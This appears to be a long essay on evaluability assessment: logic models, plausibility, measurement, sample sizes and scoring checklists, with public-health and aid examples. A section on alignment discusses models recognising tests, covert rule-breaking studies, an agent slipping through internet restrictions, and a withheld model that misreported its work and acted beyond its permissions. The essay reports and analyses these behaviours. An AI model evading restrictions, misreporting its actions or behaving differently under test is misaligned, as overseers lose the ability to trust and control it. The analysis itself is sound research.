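Evidence from elsewhere is often the best guide, but it is more useful for ruling out a program than for showing that it will work. Leviton and colleagues give the example of a 13-city trial of HIV prevention for young men who have sex with men. The evidence for the program's components came from studies in better-resourced settings and mostly with older men. Before the trial, researchers assessed which local organisations could deliver the prescribed activities and get young men to take part. Organisations that could do neither had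 no realistic chance of reproducing the earlier results, but only the trial could show whether those that could do both would reproduce them.

Experts can also find a program plausible just because it sounds sensible. When a panel in the United States screened ideas for preventing childhood obesity, its members at first assumed that the school wellness policies required by Congress would improve school food and give children more chance to exercise. But after looking at the 146 policies that people nominated, they rated only four as promising.

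### A program that failed and a policy that passed

Leviton and colleagues describe two assessments at opposite extremes. In one, the students assessed the program that taught schoolchildren about their organs. The program failed the agreement test because the manager, the teachers and the funder kept to their different aims, and the plausibility test because it was unlikely to change how children lived.

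The chain in that program has an obvious gap, because a child may learn what the liver does and still eat whatever is on the table at home. Schools organised field trips to the program, so many children may have come only once, which is very little exposure to change their habits. The students recommended ways to make the program more likely to affect lifestyles, and some simple, cheap data to collect for each of the three aims.

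The other assessment dealt with New York City's rules on food, exercise and television in day care, which cover about 300,000 children in some 1,600 centres. The rules ban sugary drinks, limit juice to six ounces a day and require low-fat milk for children over two. Each day, children over a year old must have at least an hour of physical activity and may watch no more than an hour of television or video. City inspectors check that the centres comply.

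A team working for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a health charity, drew up a preliminary logic model from documents and then spent two and a half days in the city. It concluded that the city had fully implemented the rules, that resources were adequate and that stakeholders found the rules acceptable. The team thought it highly plausible that the rules would improve conditions in day care and so contribute to a healthy weight. The city's logic model allowed roughly one to three years for changes such as fewer sugary drinks, and three to six for lasting improvements in eating and activity.

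The day care rules differ from the organ program mostly in the first few steps of the chain. If a centre stops serving sugary drinks, the children drink fewer of them that day, whether or not they have learned anything about nutrition. The goal is modest too, since the rules only have to contribute to better eating and exercise among children in day care. The later steps are less certain, because a child who drinks water at the centre may have more soda in the evening, and the effect on weight depends on the whole day.

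The assessment led to an evaluation in two phases. The first, under way in 2009, looked at why some centres complied better than others. It had a comparison group because the city had decided to offer help to centres in three poor districts before similar centres elsewhere. The second was to compare how children ate and moved in centres with high and low compliance. This would test the strongest part of the chain, because the researchers would observe the children only in day care.

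New York's result is weaker evidence for the method than it may look. An expert panel had already picked the rules as promising from 458 nominations, only 53 of which went on to an assessment. The team visited only a couple of the 1,600 centres, and the official responsible for the rules invited the stakeholders who discussed the preliminary findings. The conclusion could still be right, but a wider sample might have found more centres that ignored the rules.

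Most programs probably fall between these two, and some can pass after a change. The US government's block grant for community mental health services began in 1981 and had never been evaluated when a federal performance review called for an evaluation. The assessors found that local and federal stakeholders disagreed about the goals, and that the activities and money were too limited to have any plausible effect on mental health across the population. Later discussions produced a logic model with lower expectations and shared responsibility between the federal government and the states, and an evaluation design that everybody could accept. Lowering the goal helped with both problems, perhaps because people agree more easily on a result that nobody will be blamed for missing. But a program can become evaluable by promising so little that success no longer justifies the money.

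### Numerical targets for the steps in between

Plausibility is a low standard, since many programs that seemed plausible turn out in rigorous trials to have small effects or none. In *When is a Program Ready for Rigorous Impact Evaluation?*, Epstein and Klerman (2012) also point out that even programs with good results in a first trial often fail a second one, with a wider population or at several sites. They think this is partly because funders move to trials too quickly, and they propose an additional check based on what they call a falsifiable logic model.

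*Purposeful Program Theory*, a book on theories of change and logic models, shows why intermediate steps matter with the example of a policy that delivers apples to people to improve their health. An evaluator who measures only deliveries and health learns little from a null result. If she also checks whether people ate the apples, she can tell whether the policy failed before it could test the theory that apples improve health, or whether people ate them and were no healthier, which puts the theory itself in doubt.

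Most logic models already include such steps, but rarely with numbers. According to *Criteria 4*, a page from University of Wisconsin Extension's guide to logic models, a model is testable if it is clear, specific and complete enough for someone to track progress. A diagram with an arrow from "participants attend course" to "participants find work" might pass, yet if only 5 people out of 100 attend, the staff can still say that participants attended. Epstein and Klerman want designers to write down numerical targets for the intermediate outcomes, so that it is visible when the program misses them. An evaluator compares these targets with what happens to participants while the program is running, without a control group at this stage.

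An invented job-training course offers places to 100 unemployed people. The funder thinks the course is worth its cost if it leads to 21 jobs that people would not otherwise have found. Similar courses elsewhere have produced about three such jobs for every ten people who complete them, so 70 people need to complete this one. The designers expect 90 people to enroll and 20 of them to drop out.

| Step | Target in the logic model | First year |
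|---|---|---|
| Places offered | 100 | 100 |
| Places filled | 90 | 60 |
| People who complete the course | 70 | 30 |
| Extra jobs, at three for every ten completers | 21 | 9 |

With 30 people completing it, the course would need to produce 21 extra jobs among them, a rate of 70 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for similar courses. The funder can see from an attendance register that this is very unlikely, and doesn't need a control group because nobody outside the course could have completed it.

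The staff have to improve both recruitment and retention if 70 people are to finish the course. Half of those who started dropped out, whereas the plan allowed for about 22 per cent. If the staff filled 90 places but half the participants still left, 45 people would finish. If 60 people started, as now, and only the planned share dropped out, about 47 would finish.

Going straight to a trial here would have risked a misleading result. Suppose 40 per cent of such people find work within a year anyway, and the evaluator compares 100 people offered the course with 100 who are not. She would have a better than four in five chance of detecting the planned 21 extra jobs at the 5 per cent level, but only about a one in four chance of detecting 9. To have a good chance of detecting the smaller effect, she would need nearly 500 people in each group. The smaller trial would most likely end in a report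 of no effect, which a reader could easily take to mean that the training does not work, even though it might work quite well for the few who finish it.

Epstein and Klerman conclude from their examples that checks of this kind would let funders identify many programs as unlikely to show an impact, without the cost and long wait of a trial. In a later paper, they consider whether to refine or abandon such programs. ASPE, the planning and evaluation office of the US health department, similarly advises using observations and routine performance data to test a model's elements, and recommends allowing enough time because the work takes repeated attempts.

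Passing the check proves much less than failing it. If 70 people complete the course and 50 of them find jobs, the course may have helped, or it may have attracted people who would have found work without it. Only a comparison group can distinguish these explanations. A failure can also be misleading. Some of the 30 people who dropped out may have left because they had found a job, perhaps with the help of the first few sessions. People outside the program can also achieve some outcomes, such as a higher income. If their incomes fell while participants' incomes stayed flat, the program may have had a real benefit.

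The target of 70 in the example depends on the funder's judgement of what the course is worth and on results from other places, either of which could be wrong. Staff who expect to lose their funding if they miss a target have reason to set it low. It is safer to work backwards from the smallest effect that would justify the cost, as in the example, and to write the targets down before the first data arrive. Otherwise people can easily persuade themselves that 30 completers was what they had hoped for.

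### An evaluable theory can be false

A theory can be evaluable and still be wrong. Davies notes in a comment on his checklist that a theory of change may be clear and plausible, with good data available, and people may still not behave as it assumes. For example, the cycling lessons could meet every criterion, and an evaluation could then show that children forget the skills within a month. The town would have learned something useful, and the assessor would have been right to approve the evaluation.

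Judging plausibility blurs this distinction a little, because the assessor is already guessing whether the theory is true. A researcher could evaluate the organ program by having half the schools visit this year and the others next year, and recording what the children eat. The students' doubts about lifestyles are a reason to expect that the money would be wasted, not that the study would be impossible. Funders who evaluate only what experts already believe in will seldom find out that the experts were wrong. A large, popular and expensive program of this kind might therefore be worth evaluating because experts doubt it, provided that somebody would close it after a bad result.

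Davies's comment also describes the opposite case, a sound theory that nobody can evaluate because it is badly expressed. Suppose the cycling instructors say that the lessons work by giving children "road confidence". They may have noticed that children who have ridden in traffic with an adult become better at predicting what drivers will do. But confidence could equally mean that a child takes more risks. An evaluator who measured it with a questionnaire might find no connection with injuries and reject a theory that the instructors never held. If the instructors say instead that after two lessons on a real road most children will slow down when a car ahead is about to turn, an evaluator can watch a junction and count how many do.

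## Whether the outcomes can be measured and the findings used

Once the cycling instructors have said what they expect children to do at a junction, an evaluator can count how many do it. She still needs a count that other people will believe, something to compare it with, and a council that might act on the result.

### Valid and reliable indicators

In Davies's checklist for DFID, an indicator is valid if it captures what is expected to happen, and reliable if different observers would find the same thing. A written quiz on road signs would be very reliable, since any two markers would give a child the same score. But it would not be a valid indicator of safe riding, because a child can know what a sign means and still ride past it. The riding test is closer to what the council cares about, though two examiners may disagree on whether a quick glance counts as looking over the shoulder.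 The team can check this by having both examiners score the same thirty rides, and if the examiners disagree about ten of them, the test needs a clearer rule.

Poor reliability is usually the easier problem to fix. Examiners' random mistakes make the program's effect harder to detect, but testing more children makes up for that. Testing more children doesn't help if the quiz measures the wrong thing or instructors mark their own pupils generously.

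Whether an indicator is valid also depends on the program's goal. Governments have taxed sweetened drinks for different reasons. *How should we evaluate sweetened beverage tax policies?* (Ng, Colchero and White, 2021) describes the British levy of 2018, which charges 18 pence a litre on drinks with at least 5 grams of sugar per 100 millilitres and 24 pence on those with more than 8. Its main purpose was to make companies reduce the sugar in their drinks. An evaluator who counted only the litres sold might report no effect even if every company had halved the sugar in its bottles. Mexico charges one peso a litre on drinks with added sugar, however much they contain, so purchases are a more natural measure there. Philadelphia wanted money for preschool places, parks and libraries, so its tax could meet that goal even if people drank as much soda as before.

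### Baselines, comparisons and attribution

An existing baseline can still be useless. Davies's checklist covers whether the raw data survive or only a summary, whether anyone knows how the sample was chosen, and whether the original questionnaire is available, since an evaluator needs it to repeat the survey. National statistics may not include figures for a single town. Figures for several earlier years are much better than a figure for one year, because they show how much the numbers vary and whether they were already falling.

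Attribution means working out how much of a change the program caused. Suppose the share of children who look over their shoulders before turning rises from 20 to 50 per cent in the schools with lessons. In the schools still waiting for lessons, it rises from 20 to 30 per cent, perhaps because the children are half a year older. The evaluator would credit the lessons with 20 of the 30 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the lessons, which is easier to believe if the town chose the schools by lot.

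Even a good comparison can give the wrong answer. Children at schools without the lessons may copy friends who had them, which makes the lessons look less effective than they are. Ng and colleagues describe a similar problem with drinks taxes, where people shop across the border, and evaluators have to watch for this more closely when the taxed area is smaller. They also warn about policies introduced at the same time. If the town lowers the speed limit everywhere in the month the lessons begin, the schools can still be compared because both groups get slower traffic, but if it lowers the limit only around the schools with lessons, nobody can separate the two effects.

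Much of this depends on routine records. The evaluator has to know which children attended which lessons and be able to find the children in the comparison group again. Davies also asks the assessor to check how often staff collect data on each indicator, how much of it is missing, and whether they have the budget to keep collecting it.

### A sound program too small to evaluate

Suppose the lessons prevent a third of injuries among children aged ten to twelve. The town gives them to half its schools, chosen at random, and the hospital's records are perfect. The town usually has six admissions a year, so the evaluator expects three a year from the schools without lessons and two from the schools with them. How long would she have to wait to tell that difference from chance?

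Let C be the total number of admissions she expects from the schools without lessons over the whole study. She then expects 2C/3 from the other schools, a difference of C/3. Counts of rare, independent events have a variance about equal to their expected value, so the difference has a standard deviation of √(C + 2C/3), or √(5C/3). For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5 per cent level, the expected difference has to be about 2.8 standard deviations:

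C/3 = 2.8 × √(5C/3), which gives C = 2.8² × 15 ≈ 118

At three admissions a year, that takes this town about 39 years. Forty similar towns could do it together in one year. If the lessons prevent only 9 per cent of injuries, as in the earlier plausibility estimate, this town would need more than 600 years.

For the riding test, if 20 per cent of untrained children look over their shoulders and 50 per cent of trained ones do, the evaluator needs about 2.8² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) / 0.3², or 36 children in each group. She should test more than that, because children in the same school tend to resemble each other, but it is still only a few weeks' work. The town can learn fairly easily whether the lessons change how children ride, but it would have to take from elsewhere the assumption that better riding means fewer injuries.

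The assessor should do this arithmetic before anyone designs a study. A program that fails it may still be good. The sensible response is usually to pool data with other places or measure a more common outcome and, if neither is possible, to decide on the evidence already available.

### Who would decide differently

An evaluation is useful to a decision maker if at least one plausible result would change what she does. The assessor can test this by describing several results to the council and writing down what it would do after each.

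A rough calculation also gives an upper limit on what to spend on an evaluation. Suppose three more years of lessons cost £90,000, and the council believes there is a 70 per cent chance that they work. It values the benefit at £150,000 if they do and at nothing otherwise. If it pays for the lessons without an evaluation, its expected gain is 0.7 × £150,000 − £90,000, or £15,000. If a perfect evaluation first showed whether the lessons work, the council would pay for them only if they did, and its expected gain would be 0.7 × £60,000, or £42,000. A perfect evaluation is therefore worth at most the difference, £27,000, to this council, and a real one is worth less. Other towns might also learn from the evaluation, which is a reason to share its cost.

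A useful study can come too late to affect a decision. If the council sets its budget in March and the results arrive in May, the money is already committed. Davies's checklist also includes whether the stakeholders could cope with negative findings, and whether an earlier evaluation has put them off taking part. The assessor should be somewhat cautious about a manager's enthusiasm for evaluation until she has asked what he would do with a bad result.

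### The five questions of Ogilvie and colleagues

The test of use matters most when several programs compete for one evaluation budget. Ogilvie, Cummins and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing the Evaluability of Complex Public Health Interventions*, wrote five questions for that situation, using England's Healthy Community Challenge Fund as their case. In slightly simplified wording, they are:

1. Where is the intervention in its development, from first idea to full roll-out?
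2. How will a study of it affect policy decisions?
3. How large are its effects likely to be, and who will feel them?
4. How will the findings add to the existing scientific evidence?
5. Is it practicable to evaluate the intervention in the time available?

*Prioritisation processes for programme implementation and evaluation in public health* (Atwal, Schmider and colleagues, 2023) explains the reasoning behind each question. The stage of development limits what kind of study is possible, since an intervention that is still an idea has no results to measure. The policy question is whether the evidence has a "customer", and what kind of evidence that customer needs. A minister deciding whether to expand a program may need its cost per case prevented, while its manager wants to know why people drop out. On size, interventions that could do the most for the most people usually take priority.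 But a small and untried one may still deserve a study if it could do serious harm, widen or narrow inequalities, spread widely, or turn out to be a promising new type. A well-researched intervention needs no further study unless something specific is missing, such as how it works or whether it works in another population. The last question covers money as well as time, and whether anyone can separate the intervention's effects from everything else going on.

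The town's cycling lessons would do badly on several of these questions. Their effect on injuries is small, the idea is not new, and studying injuries in one town is impractical. A riding test would do better on the last question, but the council would have to say that it cared about the result.

Ogilvie and colleagues meant the questions to structure a debate among researchers, funders and policymakers, and cautioned against using them as a checklist. Two groups could therefore discuss the same program and reach opposite conclusions, and the questions give no way to decide between them. There are few alternatives. Atwal and colleagues reviewed 40 studies of how public health bodies set priorities. The studies contained more than 300 criteria between them, but only the paper by Ogilvie and colleagues proposed criteria for choosing what to evaluate. *Evaluability* (2018), British government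 guidance that has since been withdrawn, recommended the questions especially where funding is limited. Ng and colleagues recommend them for drinks taxes.

### Why alignment outcomes are hard to measure

Alignment research has the same problem as the hospital admissions, but more severely. The main concern is that a very capable AI system will act against the intentions of the people responsible for it and do serious damage. Such failures are rare in any one use of today's systems, and failures of the systems that worry researchers most are still in the future.

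Rarity alone means that measuring a failure rate takes many tests. If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. After ten thousand clean tests, the rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a system that handles a million tasks a day. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean tests, all of which would have to resemble real use.

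Researchers studying systems that do not yet exist have to use a proxy outcome, a measurable result that stands in for one they cannot observe directly. They might count how often a model lies about what it did in an invented office task, or how often it tries to get around a restriction. The riding test is also a proxy for injuries, but forty towns could pool their records to find out whether children who ride better are injured less. Nobody can yet check whether models that lie less in tests lead to fewer disasters later.

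Developers can partly check test results against incidents in actual use, by seeing whether the models that did worst in tests also cause the most trouble. In September 2026 an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company's new monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, according to *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. Logs of such incidents are probably better evidence than another invented scenario, but they cover only the systems in use now, and only the misbehaviour that monitoring catches.

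### Models that recognise a test

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave differently, just as children ride more carefully when an examiner is watching. A test of its conduct would then no longer be a valid indicator of what it does elsewhere.

Needham, Edkins and colleagues examined the first half of this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from public tests and others from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. The score was the chance that a model would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, scored 0.83, against 0.92 for a simple human baseline. Both models and people did better on transcripts of agents, which use tools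 to carry out tasks over many steps, than on ordinary chats. The models were also much better than chance at working out what a test was for.

These figures come from models that are now well over a year old, and more capable models may well do better. But the experiment measured only whether a model can tell when asked, not whether it considers the question unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

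*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, came closer to the second half. The researchers were testing a training method meant to reduce covert rule-breaking, and noticed that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert behaviour became less common when the researchers altered the reasoning to strengthen that belief, and more common when they weakened it. They therefore could not rule out that part of the improvement after training came from models recognising the tests.

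Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of tempting situations, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises half the tests, the measured rate is 1 per cent. If a new training method has no effect except to raise that share to 80 per cent, the measured rate falls to 0.4 per cent, and the method appears to have cut misbehaviour by more than half. Running ten times as many tests would make the measurement more precise but would not correct the error.

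Recognition could also bias the results the other way. A model that treats a scenario as a game might break a rule it would follow if the scenario appeared to involve real people. The error is hard to correct for because its direction is unknown.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that Apollo Research had looked at the model before release and decided not to give a formal assessment. The model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. This was in effect an evaluability assessment, which concluded that the model was not yet ready to be evaluated. It was one group's judgement about one set of tests, and others might have found a way to continue. More realistic tests should help, but each improvement may last only until models learn to recognise the new tests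 too.

### Safety scores that follow capability

A proxy can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues looked for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They combined each model's results on a range of capability tests into a single score, using the one dimension that accounted for most of the differences between models. They calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety test matched their ranking on that score. The match was close for many of the safety tests, including TruthfulQA, a widely used set of questions that invite common misconceptions. But some measures of social bias had little relation to capability.

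For an assessor, this is a problem of attribution. If scores on a test rise with every larger model, a research group that reports a higher score this year has not shown that its work caused the increase, because the score would probably have risen anyway. A fair comparison needs two models of about the same capability, one trained with the group's method and one without.

A safety test can be worth keeping even if it correlates with capability. More capable models may be safer in some respects, for instance because they misunderstand fewer instructions, and users benefit whatever the cause. A low correlation does not show that a test is valid, since random scores would also be uncorrelated with capability. The correlation is most useful for deciding who should get credit for an improvement in safety scores and where more research funding would make a difference.

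The group later tried to build a better measure in *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), which separated honesty from accuracy. They first established what a model believed, then pressured it to say something else, and counted a lie only when the statement contradicted the belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest. A rise in the honesty score would therefore be harder to explain by scale alone, though a model that recognises the test could still distort the score.

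### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of the company's standards in internal alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it had problems with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". It went ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

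This comes close to what Wholey wanted from an evaluation. Somebody with the authority to act received a bad result and made a different decision, even though the company's annual developer conference was the next day. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* had already described a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use" for the predecessor, so the company was used to treating such tests as a condition for going ahead. But the tests may not have been the only reason. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining incidents in which its agents broke into other organisations' systems, and another one would have been very damaging. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the same results would have stopped a release a year earlier.

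The decision also shows that the tests measured more than capability, since a more capable model did worse on them. They also didn't simply reward caution. A model that refused to do anything would never exceed its permissions, so a score for staying within scope means little without a measure of whether the work gets done. Mint and CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* both report that Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", on which the new model had improved.

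The tests measured how one model behaved in OpenAI's own trials, compared with its predecessor. Reuters, CBS News and Mint do not name the tests or report any scores or threshold, so an outsider cannot judge how far the model fell short or whether a second team would have found the same. The tests did not measure harm in public use, because the public never used the model, and they could not show how a much more capable system would behave.

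It is also unclear how often the model recognised that it was being tested. If models behave better when they recognise a test, this model's real conduct would have been worse than its results suggested, and OpenAI was right to hold it back. If the model had passed, the same doubt would have weakened the case for releasing it. A developer deciding on a release can therefore act more easily on a bad result than on a good one.

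A funder choosing between alignment research agendas would learn much less from the episode. The two models presumably differed in many ways, and the published accounts do not identify which change in training made the new one less honest. To find out whether a particular line of research would have prevented the drop in honesty, someone would have to train otherwise similar models with and without its method and run the same tests on both.

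## Scores, thresholds and the method's own record

An assessor who has asked about goals, theory, measurement and use usually has a mixture of good and bad answers, but the funder wants to know whether to pay for an evaluation. Some assessors write a report arguing for a conclusion, while others fill in a checklist. In his 2013 review for DFID, Davies found 19 agencies using the method. Eleven had a checklist of some kind, and several of those added up the answers and compared the total with a fixed minimum.

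### Three ways of adding up

The International Labour Organization's tool has 23 questions under six headings: objectives, indicators, baseline, milestones, risk management, and the monitoring and evaluation system. The assessor answers the questions in words, gives each heading a score and multiplies it by a weight that the organisation's evaluation unit chose from experience. The total puts the project in one of four grades, the lowest of which is "not evaluable". In 2013 it was unclear whether any project had received that grade. None of the six headings covers whether anyone would act on the findings, so a project could presumably get the top grade even if its managers had no interest in an evaluation.

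The *Evaluability Assessment Template* that Charlotte Gunnarsson wrote for the UN Office on Drugs and Crime in 2012 has no weights. The program's own manager answers yes or no to the items on four lists, and the program passes a list if more than half the answers are yes. On the list about design, a manager who answers no to more than half the items should modify the program, and one who answers no to more than 80 per cent should stop it. This list has five items, so the manager should stop the program only if every answer is no. If one answer is yes, exactly 80 per cent are no, and none of the rules covers that case.

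The other lists have similar problems. The data list covers twelve kinds of record and gives baseline data no more weight than minutes of meetings or presentations, so a program with no baseline can pass if it has enough of the other records. An evaluation without an adequate budget can pass the eight-item list for practicalities if the politics, the weather and the timing are favourable. The instructions recommend using the template before a program starts, yet to pass one of the lists a program must meet at least two of three conditions: it has spent over 70 per cent of its budget, it has carried out most of its activities, and only minor ones remain. Managers had not begun to use the template when Davies wrote his review, and some of these faults would probably have become apparent once they did.

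The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to governments and companies in Latin America and the Caribbean, has a minimum score of 5 on a rating of project quality that includes evaluability. In *OVE's Proposal for Integrating Evaluability Review into the Bank's Quality Control Function* (2011), the Bank's evaluation office proposed a way to apply this minimum. Staff from outside the project team would write a critical review of the loan proposal and discuss it with the team at a meeting. The team would correct what it could before anyone scored the project. A project below the minimum would go back to the team unless the Bank's president requested a waiver.

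The office put the score last because it wanted teams to spend the meeting on the project's problems, and it kept its guidelines general to avoid what it called "teaching to the test". This seems the most sensible of the three procedures, because the score comes with a written argument that people can dispute, and a waiver at least shows when the Bank lets a weak project through.

### One program, two verdicts

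A checklist without weights still makes a judgement about importance, because it treats every item as equally important. Suppose an assessor rates the town's cycling lessons out of ten on four tests, with the riding test as the outcome. She gives 4 for agreement on goals, because the council and the head teachers still want different things, and 7 for plausibility, because the lessons probably do change how children ride. She gives 8 for measurement, but only 3 for use, because the council has more or less promised to keep the lessons. The town has decided to evaluate any program that scores at least 5.

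| Test | Score out of 10 | Weights favouring theory and data | Weights favouring agreement and use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goals | 4 | 15% | 35% |
| Plausible theory | 7 | 35% | 15% |
| Measurable outcomes | 8 | 35% | 15% |
| Likely use | 3 | 15% | 35% |
| Weighted total | | 6.3 | 4.7 |

The lessons pass under the first set of weights and fail under the second, although the facts about them are the same. With equal weights, they would score 5.5 and pass.

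Real evaluators differ in much the same way. In *Evaluability perspectives*, Boodhoo and Louw-Potgieter (2020) asked evaluators in the United States, Britain, Brazil and South Africa to sort 19 criteria into five levels of importance. The most common view emphasised an explicit program theory and evidence that staff had carried out the program as planned, and often gave little weight to whether stakeholders would cooperate or had the authority to act. Evaluators with the second most common view ranked that authority near the top, along with agreement among stakeholders and openness about the purpose of the evaluation. Among the Americans, 22 people represented each view. The split is probably less sharp in the profession as a whole, because the analysis dropped people who did not clearly fit one view, and only 121 of the 229 evaluators remained.

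Any weighted total also lets a strength make up for a weakness. A program that scored 10 on the first three tests and 0 on use would get 7.5 with equal weights, even though its evaluation would be wasted. An agency could avoid this by setting a separate minimum for each test. It would still have to choose the minimums, but a good baseline could no longer compensate for a council that has already made its decision.

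Davies wrote on his blog, MandE NEWS (2012), that an assessor looking at a single program may need only a rough sense of which criteria matter most. Weighted scores become useful when an agency compares many programs. He later suggested that assessors could choose new weights for each program and explain them, but found no agency that did.

### Two criteria out of thirteen

A short checklist might do nearly as well as a long one if scores on most items tend to rise and fall together. Some evidence comes from a study for the Swedish aid agency Sida by Poate, Riddell and colleagues (2000), which rated 28 democracy and human rights projects in Latin America and South Africa on 13 criteria. According to a later analysis that Davies cites from his blog, two of the criteria were enough to pick out 86 per cent of the most evaluable projects: whether the project had identifiable outputs, and how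 easily an evaluator could attribute the benefits to the project alone.

The result would appeal to an agency with hundreds of projects, which could screen them all on two questions and study the doubtful ones more closely. But the sample had only 28 projects, so 86 per cent could mean, for instance, six out of seven or twelve out of fourteen. Thirteen criteria also make 78 possible pairs, and the best pair will usually predict better on the projects used to choose it than on new ones. If the two criteria counted towards the overall rating, they would partly predict it for that reason alone. The figure also does not show how many of the less evaluable projects would have passed the same two questions.

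The ratings may also have been flawed. The people the team interviewed were unfamiliar with the idea of evaluability, and many mistook the visit for an evaluation by Sida, which would have given them a reason to present their projects favorably.

### What a threshold assumes

D'Ostie-Racine, Dagenais and Ridde (2013) had a more basic difficulty when they used Wholey's framework to assess the evaluation strategy of a non-governmental organisation in West Africa. They had to decide how much evidence was enough to count a condition as met, for example that the strategy's goals were feasible. They searched the literature for guidance and reported that, to their knowledge, "no authors have addressed this point". The UN drugs office's 50 per cent threshold has the same problem. It is a natural number to choose, but having twice as many documents does not make a program twice as ready for evaluation.

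Heidi Monk, who reviewed the method for Canada's International Development Research Centre in 2012, objected to using any fixed list. A checklist that includes a clear program theory, precise indicators and a baseline suits only evaluations that need all three. A goal-free evaluator, for instance, does not need a program theory. Monk therefore proposed a worksheet for a conversation between an evaluation specialist and the officer commissioning the evaluation, in which the specialist could add, drop or rephrase questions.

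This objection is weaker against an agency that openly wants one kind of evaluation. The Inter-American Development Bank defines evaluability as a project's ability to show in measurable terms the results it intends to deliver, so it can reasonably insist on indicators. Yet even the bank's guidelines allow an experimental project to have a only partly defined theory, provided the project exists partly to test an idea whose effects are poorly known and its design allows for that test. A fixed checklist without this exception would count against the projects from which the agency might learn most.

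Davies accepts much of the criticism but thinks that Monk's conversations would vary too much in thoroughness, so an agency could not compare its programs afterwards or find out which problems were most common. He would keep the scored checklist and treat the total as an index of difficulty, a measure of how many obstacles an evaluation would face and how serious they are. If the score is poor, the manager has to explain how the program will collect the missing data, or a consultant bidding for the evaluation has to explain which methods would overcome the problem. Davies advises against minimum scores unless an agency has very good grounds for them.

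Davies's proposal removes the false precision of a pass mark, but somebody still has to decide when the obstacles are too great. An agency with twenty programs and money for five evaluations can rank the programs without a pass mark, although the ranking still depends on the weights. A funder with one program has nothing to rank, so the separate scores are more useful to her than the total. The scores for the cycling lessons would show her that the data are good and the council is the obstacle, and she could ask the councillors what result would change their minds before spending any money.

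### Few evaluations followed

Evaluability assessment ought to lead to better evaluations or fewer useless ones. Debra Rog's 1985 review of assessments by US federal agencies is the earliest substantial evidence on this. Leviton and colleagues, who include Rog, report that the assessments used much the same tasks and methods but varied considerably in cost and scope. Most offered options for managing the program better, measuring its performance and designing an evaluation, but few evaluations followed.

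A critic could reasonably call this a failure, since agencies paid to prepare for studies they did not carry out. But the method exists partly to prevent premature evaluations, and if most of the programs were unready, a working method would lead to few evaluations. A third possibility is that managers mainly wanted advice on their programs. Leviton and colleagues somewhat favour this explanation, recalling that investigators first expected the method to improve outcome evaluations but with experience came to value it as a guide to program development.

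Some assessments may also have been done with no evaluation planned to follow, because Wholey's department used them to spend its evaluation funds. After Wholey left government, use of the method fell sharply, and agencies may have lost interest in the evaluations as well.

Rog's finding fits all of these explanations. Choosing between them would require comparing the recommendation in each assessment with what the agency did next. The agencies ignored the assessors if most of their verdicts were "ready" and no study followed, but took their advice if most were "not ready". It would also help to know how often similar programs that had no assessment were evaluated. Davies describes a company that found its own planned evaluation unfeasible, and the study did not go ahead, but one case does not show how common this was.

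### The Inter-American Development Bank's reviews

The Bank has the longest record, and it was the only agency Davies found that had examined its own experience. Its evaluation office used the same instrument to score every project approved in 2001, 2005 and 2009. (Davies at one point dates the second group to 2006, but the Bank's own reports give 2005.) According to the IDB account of the method, anonymous reviewers who had not helped prepare a project examined its proposal in depth and then rated it on a scale. They covered nine aspects of the design, from the diagnosis of the problem to the baselines and monitoring arrangements.

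The 2005 designs were somewhat better than those of 2001, but the 2009 designs were worse than those of 2001 on eight of the nine aspects. IDB's *Evaluability Review of Bank Projects 2009* (2010) called it "a curious paradox" that evaluability had become central to the Bank's thinking about project design while the projects had "deteriorated markedly".

The decline in scores counts against the method, but it is not conclusive. Both the number of projects and the amount of money lent had doubled, so staff may have had less time for each design. The Bank had no comparison group, and Davies points out that the 2009 designs might have been even worse without the reviews. The reviewers may also have become stricter over the eight years, even with the same instrument. The office also describes these as reviews of approved projects. If so, the reviews could not have improved the designs they covered,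 and the decline mainly shows that publishing poor scores did not lead later teams to do better.

From 2011, the Bank's managers instead scored their own projects on revised criteria, and the evaluation office checked a sample. In the first check, the office reached scores similar to the managers' for loans backed by governments, but it could not validate the scores for loans to private companies. IDB's *2011 Evaluability Review of Bank Projects* (2012) reports "significant progress" in the design of the government-backed projects. IDB's *Evaluability Review of Bank Projects 2012* (2013) again covers only government-backed projects, because the Bank was still revising its tools for the others.

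It is hard to know how much of this progress was real. The new scores are not comparable with the old ones, and teams now knew the criteria and needed a minimum score to get a loan approved. Some improvement is likely, since a team can't easily invent a baseline. But according to Davies, the evaluation office warned in 2011 that projects with high scores might still turn out not to be evaluable. When the office looked at projects after approval, it found no sign that teams had filled the gaps in their plans as intended. The World Bank's evaluation group recommends in a blog post that assessments be used strategically rather than required, because evaluation can easily become a ritual.

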